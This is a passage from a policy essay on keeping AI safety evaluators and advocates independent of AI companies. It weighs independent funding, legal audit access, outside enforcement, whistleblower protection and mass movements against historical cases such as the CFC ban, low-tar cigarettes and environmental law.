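Widespread public concern is probably the more important difference, because reformers can use it without a company's permission. In 1975, before any national ban, the household-products company Johnson Wax gave up CFC aerosols and other large companies followed. This put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In a British survey cited by Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, 72 per cent of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from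 62 per cent in 2023. The test ban is a warning, because public interest faded as the fallout declined. An AI company could similarly calm people by fixing the harms they can see.

Several governments can also regulate AI, whereas only one government at home mattered to the atomic scientists. If Washington does little, California or the European Commission can still act. This gives reformers more than one chance, but also gives companies a reason to ask for a single weak rule.

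### Do the proposed remedies work?

The conservative case supports independent funding as a remedy, if the funders share the goal. Governments can also provide it. Bengio's non-profit LawZero, which tries to build AI that is safe by design, received CAN$300 million from Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The physicists' experience after 1946 is a reason not to rely on one government.

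Philanthropy may soon become less independent of the industry. The shares that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away were worth about $110 billion at the offer price. If even 1 per cent of that went to AI safety, it would be about $1.1 billion, several times LawZero's grant, and its value would depend on Anthropic's success until the shares were sold. Evaluators who took this money would have a new conflict of interest, even if no donor tried to influence them.

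*Legal rights of access.* This remedy has some of the best support because incumbents controlled access in so many of the cases. It would also let evaluators publish unwelcome findings without losing future access to models. But legal access does not guarantee that auditors can learn what they need to know. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for AI audits. The best current practice reaches only the lowest, and auditors could rule out serious deception by a company only at the highest, which is not yet technically feasible. They also recommend legal protection for good-faith testing, so that auditors do not risk being sued for their work. Access also achieves little without a measure that tracks the harm, as the tar rating shows.

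*Outside enforcement.* The ozone treaty bound DuPont's competitors as well as DuPont, which a voluntary pledge could not have done. Private groups can also help enforce a law. A 1969 American law required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, but its wording was vague. Environmental groups realized they could sue agencies for inadequate studies, and the first court rulings interpreted the law broadly. According to Open Philanthropy, the leading environmental groups had played almost no part in passing the law, so this success owed a good deal to luck.

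Enforcement powers are dangerous because they pass to whoever holds office next. The state could make developers keep their safety promises, but it has already punished Anthropic for keeping two of them. Dividing the power among courts, regulators and private plaintiffs would make such punishment harder, but it would also make decisions slower and less consistent. As a further check, Brundage and colleagues propose a body that would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

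Whistleblower protection works best when a company is hiding a specific fact. A protected tobacco company employee might have told the public the truth about low-tar cigarettes sooner. Protection would have done nothing for Drexler, whose opponents lobbied against the feasibility study fairly openly, and it does little for AI researchers whose employers already admit the general danger. It also does not make up for lost money. Kokotajlo had to risk his shares to stay free to criticise OpenAI, so a ban on using shares to buy silence might help more than a rule against dismissal. Whistleblower protection is inexpensive and worth having, but it probably cannot change a company's direction by itself.

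Environmentalism had a broad membership and grew mostly from many small donors. The Sierra Club, one of its oldest American groups, had 16,500 members in 1960 and 246,000 in 1985, while the L5 Society had about 9,500 in 1984. A group as large as the Sierra Club can survive losing a sponsor, and politicians have reason to listen to it. By contrast, Transformer notes that AI safety advocates who worked quietly inside government won a presidential order and new rules, but the Trump administration then revoked the order and the European Union moved towards weakening its rules.

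In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht thinks a mass movement would do more harm than good. Useful AI policies change quickly as the technology changes, but large movements need simple demands and often treat changing them as betrayal. He expects that people who join out of fear for their jobs or anger at technology companies would take over the movement. Opponents could also say that rich donors had manufactured it, which would discredit existing public support. He prefers narrower groups, such as organisations of young people or artists, with their own reasons to want particular rules.

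His warning about drift is convincing, since a movement's own members can pull it away from its goals, just as an incumbent can. But experts working quietly may not be safer. The space enthusiasts had a small, well-informed leadership, and some of those leaders themselves proposed the bargain with the military. Membership would help most with demands that stay fixed and are easy to check, such as independent audits or a right to sue, and least with technical thresholds that may be out of date within a year.

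### The price of staying outside

Independence has drawbacks that critics of the companies sometimes overlook. Science for the People kept its distance from the biology establishment, and the participants at Asilomar never formally discussed its letter. Drexler kept his vision intact but had no federal money to test it. A group that refuses every compromise may avoid co-optation and still gain neither acceptance nor new advantages, the last outcome in Gamson's table.

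In AI, the companies have vastly more resources than outsiders. LawZero's grant is a little more than $200 million, about as much revenue as Anthropic earned every 27 hours in the third quarter of 2026. Bengio (2026) urges safety-minded employees to leave, but accepts that people inside the companies have far more information and resources for doing good. If they all left now, outsiders might not yet be strong enough to restrain the companies.

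Building institutions also takes time. The conservative lawyers were willing to wait decades, and thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the treaty. Benton thinks AI agents smarter than any living person may arrive within a couple of years. Someone who shares that forecast has a serious reason to work where the models are, even at some risk of being absorbed, while someone who expects the change to take thirty years has time to build institutions first.

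People can also move between the two sides, as Benton did when he left Anthropic for METR, where he can use what he learned about how a frontier developer works. The waiting period that Brundage and colleagues recommend would make such a move look more independent, but by the time it ended, the developer would have replaced the models the person knew about.
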